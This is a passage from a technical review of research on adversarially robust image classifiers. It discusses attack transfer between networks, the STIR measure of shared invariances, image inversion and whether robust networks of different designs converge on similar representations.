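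In an ordinary ResNet-50, transfer peaked just after the learning rate dropped, when the loss also became flatter (less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights). Gubri and colleagues suggest that slight adversarial training helps because it also flattens the loss. However, they use transfer as a proxy for similarity between representations, so their results can't show whether representations also become more similar when flatness improves transfer.

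A direct comparison would use two ResNet-50s with the same σ as sources in the 9,900-image test, one smoothed by Jacobian regularisation and the other slightly robust. If the slightly robust source scored clearly higher, smoothness could not be the reason. Equal scores would suggest that adversarial training has no special effect, and that any method that makes a source network smoother brings out the features it shares with others.

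### Other source networks

All ten sources in the matching experiment are ResNet-50s, because Springer and colleagues used networks that were already available. The peak could in principle be specific to that design. Awad and colleagues ran the closest later repeat on ImageNet with other designs. Their sources were DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and a small vision transformer, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They altered 2,000 photos with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested them on eight larger designs, again in both versions.

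| Source | Accuracy of ordinary destinations | Accuracy of adversarially trained destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Lower accuracy means stronger transfer. On unaltered photos, the ordinary destinations averaged 78% accuracy and the adversarially trained ones 64%. Attacks on ordinary destinations transferred better from the adversarially trained source in 27 of 32 pairs, and all five exceptions were attacks from DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0 or the small transformer. Attacks from the adversarially trained transformer transferred better than those from the ordinary one to all seven convolutional designs. The benefit of adversarial training therefore extends beyond ResNet-50, and even beyond convolutional sources.

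It is doubtful that these sources count as only slightly robust. Awad and colleagues trained them against changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value, which on a 224 by 224 photo can have an ℓ2 length of about 3. At ε = 3, transfer in the ImageNet matching test had already fallen well below its peak. Because they used only one training strength, their experiment cannot show a peak in transfer. It also does not test whether whole representations match.

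Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, that an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255 can damage a photo enough to cause errors in many networks, even if the networks have no particular weakness in common. They recommend a budget of 4/255, or attacks that must produce a chosen output, and they count only images that every network handles correctly before the attack. Such damage could account for part of the 6-point advantage over ordinary sources that Awad and colleagues found. The objection applies less to Springer and colleagues' class-targeted results, because general damage rarely produces one chosen label out of a thousand.

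Under the stricter rules, Wang and colleagues still found that attacks transferred between robust classifiers with different architectures, but only weakly between a robust and an ordinary network with the same architecture. They also tested systems that answer questions about images, changing the image encoder while keeping the language model the same. Attacks made with an ordinary CLIP encoder transferred weakly to robust encoders. In these comparisons, training affected transfer more than architecture did.

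*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with these findings. It ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack and finds no consistent relation between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transfer. The correlations for different attacks lie between −0.5 and 0.5. But a correlation coefficient measures a straight-line trend, so it can be near zero for a quantity that first rises and then falls. The ranking also leaves out undefended networks, so it does not cover the step from ε = 0 to slight robustness, where Springer and colleagues found the largest gains.

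## Measuring which input changes two networks both ignore

The attacks described so far test whether a change that moves one network's representation also moves another's. Nanda and colleagues instead look for input changes that leave one network's representation the same, and check whether a second network's representation also stays the same. They call their score Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR).

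The idea comes from robustness research, which usually uses human perception as the standard, so a good classifier should ignore whatever a person would not notice. Nanda and colleagues replace the person with another network, which they call the reference network, because experimenters can read a network's representations directly. The reference network is the source network here, since they use its internals to make the images, and the network under test is the destination network.

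### Identically represented inputs

An identically represented input (IRI) of a photo x is any image x′ to which the source network A gives the same representation:

IRI(x; A) = { x′ : r_A(x′) = r_A(x) }

An optimiser rarely reaches exact equality, so in practice Nanda and colleagues accept a small relative error δ:

‖r_A(x′) − r_A(x)‖₂ / ‖r_A(x)‖₂ ≤ δ

This set is very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a ResNet18's representation has 512, so if the network were linear, at least 2,560 independent directions of change would have no effect on its representation. Some members of the set may look nothing like x. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) treats a network's failure to respond to changes in an image's content as a fault in its own right. It is the counterpart of ordinary adversarial examples, where the network reacts to tiny changes that mean nothing,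 and a network can have both faults.

No experiment can cover the whole set, so the result depends on which members the experimenters pick. Nanda and colleagues start the inversion loop from an image of random pixels, with no budget and no penalty on unnatural images. The loop is more likely to reach some members of the set than others, although they describe the image it produces as an arbitrary member. In the linear case, the loop leaves the starting image unchanged in every direction that A ignores. Starting from noise therefore mainly tests whether the destination network also ignores noise in those directions. Scores were fairly stable across different random starting images.

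### From matched images to a score

To test a destination network B against a source network A, the procedure is:

1. Take a sample X of photos. The main experiments use 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. For each photo, alter an image of random pixels until A's representation of it matches A's representation of the photo. Call the matched images X′.
3. Run both X and X′ through B.
4. Compute the linear CKA between B's representations of the photos and B's representations of their matches.
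5. Repeat with new samples and average the results.

In symbols,

STIR(B | A) = average of CKA(r_B(X), r_B(X′))

The network after the bar, A, is the source. Ordinary CKA compares the two networks' representations of the same images, r_A(X) and r_B(X). STIR compares B's representations of two sets of images, and A affects the score only through the images made with it. Swapping A and B requires new images, so the score can depend on which network is the source. The similar measure in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* also uses inverted images but computes CKA between the two networks.

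### Why the test needs altered images

Nanda and colleagues argue that CKA on ordinary photos cannot measure shared invariance. CKA measures how well two networks' responses line up, whereas an invariance is a property of one network, whose response should stay the same when the input changes. CKA also gives the same score whichever network comes first, whereas shared invariance can depend on the order. For example, a network that gives the same output for every image ignores every change that a second network ignores, but the second network may still respond to some of the changes the first one ignores.

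Their main argument is that invariance concerns the effect of an intervention. A representation is invariant to a change if making that change to the input leaves the representation the same. CKA uses only the responses to a fixed set of photos, and a central result in causal theory is that passive observations alone cannot establish the effects of interventions. Nanda and colleagues therefore build inputs outside the dataset and run the networks on them.

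The appeal to causal theory is stronger than necessary. Passive data often mislead because a hidden factor influences both the supposed cause and its effect. A trained classifier has no such factor, because its representation depends on the image alone. A dataset that happened to contain both x and x′ would therefore reveal the invariance without any intervention, but collections of photos hardly ever contain such pairs. In the cat detector example, one altered image of a toucan distinguished a detector of ears from a detector of tails, which no number of ordinary photos would have done.

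*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) shows how much a passive score can depend on the choice of inputs. The study compared 27 speech representations with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Changing which vowel categories were compared, but not how many, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, more than the 0.0545 gap the study was trying to measure. STIR also depends on the choice of photos and starting images, but it adds inputs that are more likely to reveal a difference.

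CKA and STIR can disagree even about two versions of the same network. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (Merlin, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared each layer of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer before and after further training on CIFAR-10. The earliest layers had barely changed according to CKA, but had changed about as much as the later layers according to STIR. Some of the early-layer change measured by STIR may come from poor matches. Merlin and colleagues ran only 50 optimisation steps per image and assumed that a layer's STIR with itself is 1, which is true only when the match is close.

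### Ordinary and robust pairs

For the main experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, some normally and some adversarially with ε = 1. Networks with the same kind of training differ only in their random initial weights. The last column shows how often the two networks gave a matched image the same label.

| Source | Destination | STIR | CKA | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
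| Ordinary 2 | Ordinary 1 | 0.605 | 0.967 | 52.1% |
| Ordinary 1 | Ordinary 2 | 0.562 | 0.967 | 34.7% |
| Robust 2 | Robust 1 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 89.1% |
| Robust 1 | Robust 2 | 0.939 | 0.937 | 90.1% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.405 | 0.536 | 14.0% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 0.509 | 0.536 | 55.5% |

By CKA, the two ordinary networks are nearly identical, and slightly more alike than the two robust ones. Their score is probably so high because both networks sort photos into the same ten classes with few errors. On the matched images, CKA is much lower for the ordinary pair but only slightly lower for the robust pair.

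The STIR scores are averages of five runs and varied little between runs. CKA did not vary at all to three decimal places, so the runs apparently used the same trained networks. The small variation therefore does not show how much the scores would change with another pair of networks.

In the mixed pair, images matched in the ordinary network scored 0.405 in the robust one, and images matched in the robust network scored 0.509 in the ordinary one. Nanda and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes "bad" invariances that ordinary networks have. Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest a simpler reason. An image matched in an ordinary network probably still looks like noise to a robust one, while an image matched in a robust network resembles the photo, and an ordinary network can recognise some of that resemblance.

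Nanda and colleagues also trained a network of intermediate robustness by using one attack step per image instead of ten. In all three pairings of the ordinary, one-step and ten-step networks, the score was higher when the more robust network was the source. Between the ordinary and one-step networks, the score was 0.52 with the one-step network as the source and 0.34 with the ordinary network as the source.

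An ordinary destination scored higher with an ordinary source (0.605 and 0.562) than with a robust one (0.509). This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that slightly robust sources transfer best. In their CIFAR-10 test, ε = 1 was already well past the peak in transfer, and the STIR experiments include no network trained near that peak.

A difference between the two directions may reflect each network's general tendencies rather than anything specific to the pair. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) used 80 image classifiers from 15 design families to predict activity in the human visual cortex. Ono and colleagues altered noise until one family's predictions for it matched those for a photo, then tested the result on the other families. General tendencies of each family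 accounted for 90.7% of the squared imbalance between directions. In one test, images made with VGG networks transferred well to most families, while VGG networks responded poorly to images made with the others. MobileNet networks showed the reverse. Ono and colleagues add that these tendencies may partly reflect how hard each family is to match. The mixed pair's scores may likewise reflect only that images made with robust networks transfer well in general.

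### High scores without a match

The label column shows a weakness in STIR. The robust network agreed with the ordinary one on the labels of only 14.0% of the images matched in the ordinary network, close to the 10% expected by chance, yet the STIR score was 0.405.

CKA can produce such a result because it subtracts the average response and ignores overall scale. That is reasonable when comparing two networks with different units. But in STIR, both sets of representations come from the same network, so a shift or a change of scale is a real difference. Suppose a unit in B outputs 0, 10 and 20 for three photos and 50, 51 and 52 for their matches. No match produces an output close to its photo's, but the CKA is exactly 1 because both sets of outputs are evenly spaced.

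STIR is also 1 for the tail detectors from the linear examples if every match starts from the same blank image, even though a match in A moved B's unit only about 1% of the way to its target. B's responses to the matches are then about a hundredth of its responses to the photos. Something similar may explain the 0.405. Faint traces of the photos could shift the robust network's representation slightly in the right directions but leave it far from the representation of any photo.

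Ono and colleagues use a score that avoids this problem. They measure the squared distance between a model's responses to the photo and to its match, then divide it by the average squared distance between the model's responses to unrelated photos. A score of 0 means identical responses, and 1 means that the match is as far from the photo as an unrelated photo typically is. The average score was 0.087 within a family and 0.413 between families. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) also compares responses directly. It tests whether a change to a sentence that leaves one language model's prediction unaffected also leaves another model's prediction unaffected.

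Chance similarity matters less here than in other uses of CKA. Pure noise with 512 units and 1,000 images would score about 0.34, but the activations of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers vary along far fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. Nanda and colleagues also report scores near zero in some comparisons.

### Layers, designs and training

Nanda and colleagues measured shared invariance layer by layer in pairs of ResNet18s and pairs of VGG16s. In ordinary networks, the scores were high in the early layers and lower near the output. With adversarial training, they were high at every depth.

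The decline was steeper when one ResNet18 learned CIFAR-10 and the other learned CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The final layers of the ordinary networks scored almost zero, and STIR fell faster than CKA. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to features specific to each dataset. Here too, adversarial training raised the scores at all layers.

Scores also depend on the networks' designs. In a comparison of ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19, scores were higher when the source was a ResNet. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is because a ResNet's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve the widely shared features of the early layers. Adversarially trained networks had high scores even when their designs differed.

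As the training set for a ResNet18 grew from 5,000 to 45,000 photos in steps of 5,000, the scores between successive versions of the network rose in both directions and then levelled off.

Robustness alone does not guarantee a high score. Nanda and colleagues trained three ResNet18s, one with standard adversarial training and the others with two variants of it, TRADES and MART, whose losses treat clean and attacked images separately. The three networks had similar accuracy on both kinds of image, but their scores with one another were mostly around 0.5, compared with 0.93 for two networks that both used standard adversarial training. The networks trained with standard adversarial training and TRADES were the most similar pair. Scores were much higher with VGG16s, so the effect of the training method depends on the architecture.

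Nanda and colleagues conclude that these networks behave differently outside the range of changes they learned to withstand. This is plausible because STIR mostly tests behaviour outside that range. The networks trained against changes with an ℓ2 length of 1, while an image of random pixels is typically at an ℓ2 distance of at least 16 from a CIFAR-10 photo.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) used IRIs in a different test, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. They also found that robust pairs were the most alike, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. But they warn that two networks can ignore the same changes even if neither can use the other's representations.

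### Choosing the match to expose a difference

An inversion loop that uses only A has no reason to find the matches on which B differs most. Nanda and colleagues therefore made an adversarial version of STIR, in which the loop minimises

L(x′) = ‖r_A(x′) − r_A(x)‖₂ − ‖r_B(x′) − r_B(x)‖₂

The first term keeps the image close to the photo in A, and the second pushes it away from the photo in B. Researchers call such images controversial stimuli. The table also gives the average ℓ2 distance between a photo and an image made with this loss.

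| Source | Destination | STIR | Adversarial STIR | Distance from photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 2 | Ordinary 1 | 0.605 | 0.085 | 8.6 |
| Ordinary 1 | Ordinary 2 | 0.562 | 0.064 | 8.6 |
| Robust 2 | Robust 1 | 0.934 | 0.096 | 17.1 |
| Robust 1 | Robust 2 | 0.939 | 0.078 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.405 | 0.054 | 19.3 |
| Robust | Ordinary | 0.509 | 0.070 | 7.4 |

Every score falls below 0.1, and the robust pair loses almost all of its advantage. Nanda and colleagues conclude that in the worst case the networks share almost no invariances. They use ordinary STIR in the rest of the paper because the adversarial version barely distinguishes between pairs. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) makes the same choice for the same reason when comparing networks with people. That is a good reason to rank networks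 by the ordinary score, but it doesn't explain why the adversarial scores are so low.

Part of the fall may come from the loss, which can favour images that are not IRIs. Suppose one image matches the photo exactly in A and is 40 away from it in B, so its loss is −40. Another image is 5 away in A and 50 away in B. Its loss is lower, at −45, so the loop would select it despite the worse match in A. Nanda and colleagues do not report how closely the adversarial images matched the photos in A. If the matches were poor, the low scores exaggerate the difference between the networks. A stricter search would maximise the distance in B while keeping the distance in A within a fixed limit.

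The distances follow the destination network's training more closely than they follow the STIR score. They are between 7 and 9 for ordinary destinations and between 16 and 20 for robust ones. Adversarial training would produce this difference whatever the source network, because moving a robust network's representation takes a larger change to the photo. The largest distance, 19.3, belongs to the pair with the lowest STIR score, although Nanda and colleagues argue that pairs with higher scores need larger changes.

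### Typical matches and worst matches

Two linear networks with almost the same features can still respond very differently to the same input change if the size of the change is unlimited. Suppose network A outputs x₁ and network B outputs x₁ + 0.01x₂. If x₂ can change by at most 1, an image that matches a target image in A's output can differ from it by at most 0.01 in B's. Without that limit, changing x₂ by 1,000 moves B's output by 10 and has no effect on A's.

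An adversarial search can make many small effects add up across an image's thousands of pixel values, even though each value is limited. With 2,560 ignored directions, a random change within them typically moves one of B's units only about a fiftieth as far as the worst change of the same length. Matches that start from noise are closer to the random case. A pair of networks could therefore have a high ordinary score and a very low adversarial one even if both measurements are correct.

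If the matches in A were close, the low adversarial scores mean that B responds strongly to some differences that A ignores, so A's representation does not determine B's. They do not mean that the two robust networks have almost nothing in common. A search limited to a fixed distance from the photo would show how large a change it takes to reveal those differences.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports a similar gap between typical and chosen inputs. Layers from six models gave similar predictions about which faces resemble each other when the faces were randomly sampled. When the faces were optimised to make the models disagree, each layer's predictions differed clearly from those of every other model.

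"Shared" can therefore have a weaker meaning, that B ignores nearly all the changes found by a search from noise, or a stronger one, that B ignores every change A ignores. The two robust ResNet18s meet the weaker standard but apparently not the stronger one. The weaker standard may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether findings about one robust network will usually hold for another. Nanda and colleagues also propose using STIR to check whether an updated network keeps the old one's invariances, which could matter to safety regulators. But a high average score gives little assurance that it keeps them if an attacker can choose the inputs.

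## Do robust networks of different designs converge?

In Nanda and colleagues' tests, adversarially trained networks shared many invariances even when their designs differed. Haydn Jones, Jacob Springer, Garrett Kenyon and Juston Moore found something similar on ImageNet and proposed, in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, that robust training leads networks of almost any design to similar features. Klabunde and colleagues tested this idea three years later with more datasets and more similarity measures.

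### Nine architectures on two kinds of image

Jones and colleagues measured the linear CKA between each pair of nine ImageNet classifiers of different designs on ordinary validation photos. The average was 0.67, some of which may reflect chance similarity.

They suspected that features which occur together, such as a cat's ears and tail, inflate this score, so they repeated the comparison on inverted images. Each image starts as a photo of one class and has a target from another class. The code that Jones published minimises

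‖r(x) − r(x_t)‖₂ / ‖r(x_t)‖₂

At each step, the program scales the gradient to length 1, averages it with earlier gradients and moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1/8. It takes 2,000 steps and keeps the best image. The code limits the total change to 1,000, but this limit has no effect because the steps can move the image by at most 250 in total. Even 250 is far more than an ordinary network requires for a close match.

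The score is the CKA between the source and destination networks' representations of the same inverted images. If every match transferred perfectly, both networks would represent each inverted image as they represent its target photo, and the score would equal the CKA on the target photos. Perfect transfer would therefore give an average score of about 0.67, not 1.

The actual scores on inverted images were much lower. Jones and colleagues concluded that networks of different designs have much less in common than earlier comparisons suggested.

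Although CKA on photos can overstate the overlap between ordinary networks, CKA on inverted images can also understate it. As with the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, a destination network that is insensitive to the small changes will respond to the starting photo, even if the two networks use many of the same features to recognise the target.

### The modified universality hypothesis

The scores on inverted images rose with the robustness parameter ε. According to Jones, making a network more robust increased its similarity to networks of every other architecture, robust or not.

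The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric, which Jones and colleagues took as a sign that their representations are highly entangled. Suppose a robust network recognises a dog's face and an ordinary network recognises the texture of its nose. Adding the whole face to an image also adds the nose texture, so both networks respond, but adding only the texture may have no effect on the robust network.

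Based on these results, Jones and colleagues proposed the modified universality hypothesis, which limits the original claim to networks under a strong enough constraint. Under this hypothesis, adversarially robust networks learn similar features "regardless of exact training conditions". The suggested reason is that robust training rules out so many possible functions that networks of different designs learn similar ones. If this is right, researchers could learn something about every robust network by studying one.

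The steady rise with ε seems to conflict with the results of Springer and colleagues, whose bounded attacks transferred less well from very robust networks than from slightly robust ones. Poor matches caused by the tight limit on image changes may explain part of that drop, since Jones and colleagues let the image change as much as necessary and found no drop.

Springer and colleagues' rebuilt CIFAR-10 images are a possible counterexample, because they had no tight budget either. An ordinary network labelled far fewer of them correctly when the source had ε = 1 than when it had ε = 1/32. On such small images, though, ε = 1 is equivalent to about 7 on ImageNet, beyond the range of Springer and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Even if similarity rises with robustness up to that point, more robust networks may ignore many features that ordinary networks use.

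### More datasets and more measures

Klabunde and colleagues pointed out that the evidence for the hypothesis came only from ImageNet, relied heavily on CKA and concerned representations more than predictions. They compared seven convolutional networks on the full 1,000-class ImageNet (ImageNet1k): ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They used ε values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, though two designs were missing at some of the middle values. They also compared four designs on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset, and seven on CIFAR-10, where they stopped at ε = 1.

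Five of the seven ImageNet1k designs belong to the ResNet family, so ten of the 21 possible pairs are within that family. Klabunde and colleagues compared networks only at the same ε, so their experiments test whether robust networks resemble one another, but not whether robust and ordinary networks overlap asymmetrically.

They used four measures of similarity, all on the representation layer:

- Linear CKA compares the overall arrangement of the images in the two networks.
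- Procrustes similarity rotates or reflects one table of representations until it fits the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance.
- Jaccard similarity compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in one network with its ten nearest neighbours in the other.
- Representation topology divergence compares the shapes the images form, such as clusters and loops. It has no fixed scale, so only its trend is informative.

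The Procrustes score is

(2 − d) / 2, where d = min over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖_F

Here Q is a rotation or reflection, and both tables are centred and scaled to length 1. The distance d cannot exceed √2, so even unrelated representations score at least 0.29. Jaccard similarity, which is stricter, divides the number of neighbours the two networks share by the total number of distinct neighbours across both. If each network has ten neighbours and they share five, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

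On ImageNet1k, similarity on ordinary photos rose with ε by all four measures, although some gave lower absolute values than CKA. The rise is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of CKA. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames on Data Manifolds* (2022) supports this with another measure, which compares how networks respond to small changes around each photo. It reports that layers of different models were more similar when the models had ε = 3 and ε = 5 than when they had ε = 0.1 and ε = 5.

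For ordinary photos from ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity had a statistically significant correlation with ε. For inverted images, similarity rose with ε on all three datasets.

### Why the dataset might matter

The missing trend has different implications for ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10. Similarity on ImageNet100 photos was high overall, which left less room for a rise, and six pairs of networks at each ε were too few to detect a modest trend reliably. This result counts against the idea that networks must be robust to have similar representations, but not against the idea that robust networks have similar representations.

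Similarity on CIFAR-10 photos was not high, which is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. But the networks differed greatly in how well they had learned the task, as the accuracies on unaltered photos show:

| Dataset | ε | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet1k | 0 | 75.6% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet1k | 3 | 63.0% | 53.1% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet100 | 0 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 83.3% |
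| ImageNet100 | 3 | 70.5% | 66.5% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 88.0% | 81.5% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 69.7% | 57.5% | 86.1% |

At ε = 1, the best and worst CIFAR-10 networks were almost 29 points apart in accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues trained these networks with almost the same settings as the ImageNet ones, and the settings may not have suited such small images. Their ResNet-50 with ε = 0.5 reached 78.7%, while Springer and colleagues' network with the same design and ε reached 86.5%. A network that has learned CIFAR-10 poorly may not resemble one that has learned it well, whatever their robustness. Repeating the comparison with networks of similar accuracy would show whether the dataset itself is responsible.

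*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* finds that networks tend to be more similar when they share more of their training data or task. Every pair in the re-test shared both, so the pairs were compared under conditions that favour similarity, but this cannot directly explain the difference between datasets. Two robust networks trained on different photos, or on different classes, might have much less in common.

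### Similar representations, different predictions

If robust networks converged completely, they would give the same labels to the same photos, including the same wrong labels. Klabunde and colleagues found that the networks' predictions on ordinary photos agreed less on average as ε rose.

Two networks can disagree on a label because of a near tie. If one gives "dog" a probability of 51% and "wolf" 49%, and the other gives the reverse, their labels differ even though their predictions are almost the same. Klabunde and colleagues therefore also compared the networks' full class probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would be close to zero in this example. The networks did not converge by this measure either, so near ties do not fully explain their disagreement. The divergence also varied more from pair to pair as ε increased.

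A more important complication is that robust networks are less accurate, which can lower agreement by itself. Two accurate networks agree on most photos because both are right, and robust networks are right less often. Suppose two networks each have 76% accuracy, about the average at ε = 0, and make errors independently. They would agree on about 58% of photos, since 0.76² ≈ 0.58. At 63% accuracy, about the average at ε = 3, they would agree on about 40%. If actual agreement fell from 80% to 70%, it would be about halfway between the level expected from independent errors and complete agreement in both cases.

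Klabunde and colleagues considered this problem in an appendix. If two networks have accuracies a and b, they can agree on at most

1 − |a − b|

of the photos, because they must disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. At ε = 3, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 had accuracies of 65.9% and 66.1%, so they could have agreed on 99.8% of photos. For ResNet-18 and the widest ResNet-50, the limit was 83.4%. Observed agreement was well below these limits, so differences in accuracy did not force it to be so low.

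But they also found that agreement rose relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values. They give this less weight because the lowest value assumes, implausibly, that the networks' correct answers overlap as little as possible and that the networks never make the same mistake. Even so, the fall in raw agreement is weak evidence that robust networks become less alike. It is better evidence against complete convergence, since networks with nearly the same accuracy still often gave different labels.

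### New classifiers on robust representations

Klabunde and colleagues then tested whether the ImageNet1k networks with ε = 3 disagreed on some photos because they represented those photos very differently, while representing most others similarly. They measured similarity separately for photos on which the networks predicted the same label and photos on which they predicted different ones. The representations were more similar when the labels differed, according to CKA, Procrustes similarity and topology. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower for those photos, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour.

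The higher scores on disagreements may partly reflect sample size. CKA scores are higher by chance when there are fewer images, so chance would raise the scores on disagreements more if networks disagreed on fewer photos than they agreed on. Comparing equal numbers of photos would remove this effect. Sample size would not explain why the neighbours were almost equally similar in both groups.

They next removed each network's final linear classifier and trained a new one on the existing representations for 30 passes through the ImageNet1k training set. The new classifiers agreed with one another more often than either the original robust networks or the ordinary networks did, except in pairs that included the new ResNet-18 classifier, which performed poorly. Agreement rose even though the new classifiers were less accurate than the ones they replaced, which would normally reduce agreement.

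Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers had not finished converging. Earlier layers tend to converge before later ones, so the final classifier receives stable representations only late in training. This explanation is plausible because the training schedule divided the learning rate by ten every 30 passes through the data. For the last 30 of the 90 passes, the classifier trained at a hundredth of the initial learning rate.

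There is also a theoretical reason to expect more agreement from new classifiers. Suppose B's representation is a rotated, rescaled and shifted version of A's:

r_B(x) = sQr_A(x) + c

A classifier on A with weights w then has an exact counterpart on B, because

w · r_A(x) = (Qw/s) · (r_B(x) − c)

Fitting a linear classifier to fixed representations with the usual training loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum. If the representations differed only by a rotation, a change of scale and a shift, the two new classifiers should therefore make the same predictions after enough training. They disagreed on some photos, so either they had not fully converged or the representations differed in other ways.

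The experiment does not establish that slow convergence caused the original disagreement. The new classifiers learned from the standard training photos, whereas the original robust ones learned from adversarially altered photos, and the new ones lost some robustness. The change in training photos could also have increased agreement. Training new classifiers on adversarially altered photos would control for this. Another useful control would be to train classifiers on the representations of ordinary networks. If these classifiers also agreed much more than the networks' original ones, the improvement would have little to do with robustness.

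The experiment shows that the robust representations allow more agreement than the original classifiers achieved. A researcher could therefore reasonably expect findings about one robust network's representation layer to apply more widely than findings about its final predictions.

### Are images from robust networks easier for any network?

Only similarity on inverted images rose with ε on every dataset and by every measure. But the images also change as ε rises, because those from robust networks contain visible parts of the target. In one of Klabunde and colleagues' examples, with a fish as the target, the robust VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 both added the fish's fins and texture but not the dark background.

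The test can still work when an inverted image has visible content. If a match in one robust network requires fins, and another network responds to those fins, the two networks share a feature. The test is less informative when the image contains much more than the match requires. In the extreme case, the loop would reproduce the entire target photo, and inverted images would score the same as ordinary photos, however different the networks' features were.

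A rise in the inverted score could therefore mean only that the images have become more like ordinary photos. This could explain why the inverted score rose on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 while most scores on ordinary photos showed no clear trend, but so could real convergence on shared features. Inversion through robust networks still seems somewhat selective. The background is missing in the fish example, and Engstrom and colleagues found that such inversion recovers the main features of a target without reproducing it exactly.

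The number of optimisation steps raises another doubt. Klabunde and colleagues write that they modified each starting image in three steps and kept the best result, whereas Jones's code uses 2,000 steps. If the three steps were single gradient updates, many images may have stopped far from their targets, particularly in robust networks, which are harder to match. Both networks would then still respond mainly to the starting photo, and could score highly for the same reason they do on ordinary photos. The fins in the examples show that some images did change a good deal. The average remaining distance to the target at each ε would show whether incomplete matches contributed to the rise.

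Visible content should have the same effect whether the destination network is robust or ordinary, so comparing robust pairs with mixed pairs can help separate that effect from convergence. In Nanda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, images matched in a robust ResNet18 gave much higher STIR scores in another robust ResNet18 than in an ordinary one, which suggests that visible content alone does not explain the scores. However, those images started from random pixels, and leftover noise may have disturbed the ordinary network more than the robust one.

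*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2026) also found that images generated using a robust network are not always easy for other networks to classify. An evolutionary search found images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while leaving the activation of one class unit in a ResNet-50 nearly unchanged. Other networks, both ordinary and robust, then classified each image into one of twelve classes.

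When the search maximised the difference in pixels, images from a robust ResNet-50 (ε = 3) were easier to classify than those from an ordinary one. When it maximised the difference in a deep layer, the robust network's images became much harder to classify and the ordinary network's became easier, which reduced the robust network's advantage. This shows that the advantage depends on how the images are made, but the result may not apply to matches of the whole representation, because the search preserved only one unit and used an image generator that favours natural-looking pictures.

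Klabunde and colleagues' networks could provide a more direct test. One could invert images through a network with ε = 3, then show the same images to destination networks at every ε, keeping the design constant. Equal scores would suggest that any competent classifier can use the images' visible content. If scores rose with the destination's ε, robust networks would share something that ordinary networks lack.

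### How much of the hypothesis holds

More than one group, using more than one measure, has found that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have more similar representations than ordinary ones. The claim that robustness makes representations more similar on any dataset has less support, though the CIFAR-10 evidence against it is weak because the networks were uneven. Klabunde and colleagues did not retest the asymmetric overlap between robust and ordinary networks, but Nanda and colleagues observed a similar asymmetry with a different score.

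The phrase "regardless of exact training conditions" is too broad. Klabunde and colleagues used only one adversarial training method, so we can infer little about other methods from their results. Nanda and colleagues' comparison of three robust training methods suggests that the choice of method matters, at least for some designs. Most of the evidence on architecture also comes from convolutional networks, although Athanasiadis and colleagues found that robust vision transformers were more alike than ordinary ones in their test.

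CKA similarity on ImageNet1k was still rising at ε = 3, so more robust networks might be even more alike. Klabunde and colleagues point out that greater robustness has a drawback for interpretability research, because accuracy falls as ε rises and a network robust enough to stand in for all the others may be too different from the networks people use. In their ImageNet1k comparison, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% at ε = 0 to 62.8% at ε = 3.

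## Matched images judged by other networks and by people

Images inverted through a robust network contain visible parts of their target, so any competent classifier might find them easy to label. People are useful as additional judges because they recognise objects without sharing a classifier's design or training. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested people and other networks on images matched in one network, and did the same with sounds.

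### Model metamers

In colour vision research, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. A model metamer is an image or sound that a network represents almost exactly as it does a natural one, though the two may look or sound quite different. The identically represented inputs in the STIR experiments are metamers for the representation layer. Feather and colleagues made metamers for layers at many depths, including eight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from the first convolutional layer to the class scores.

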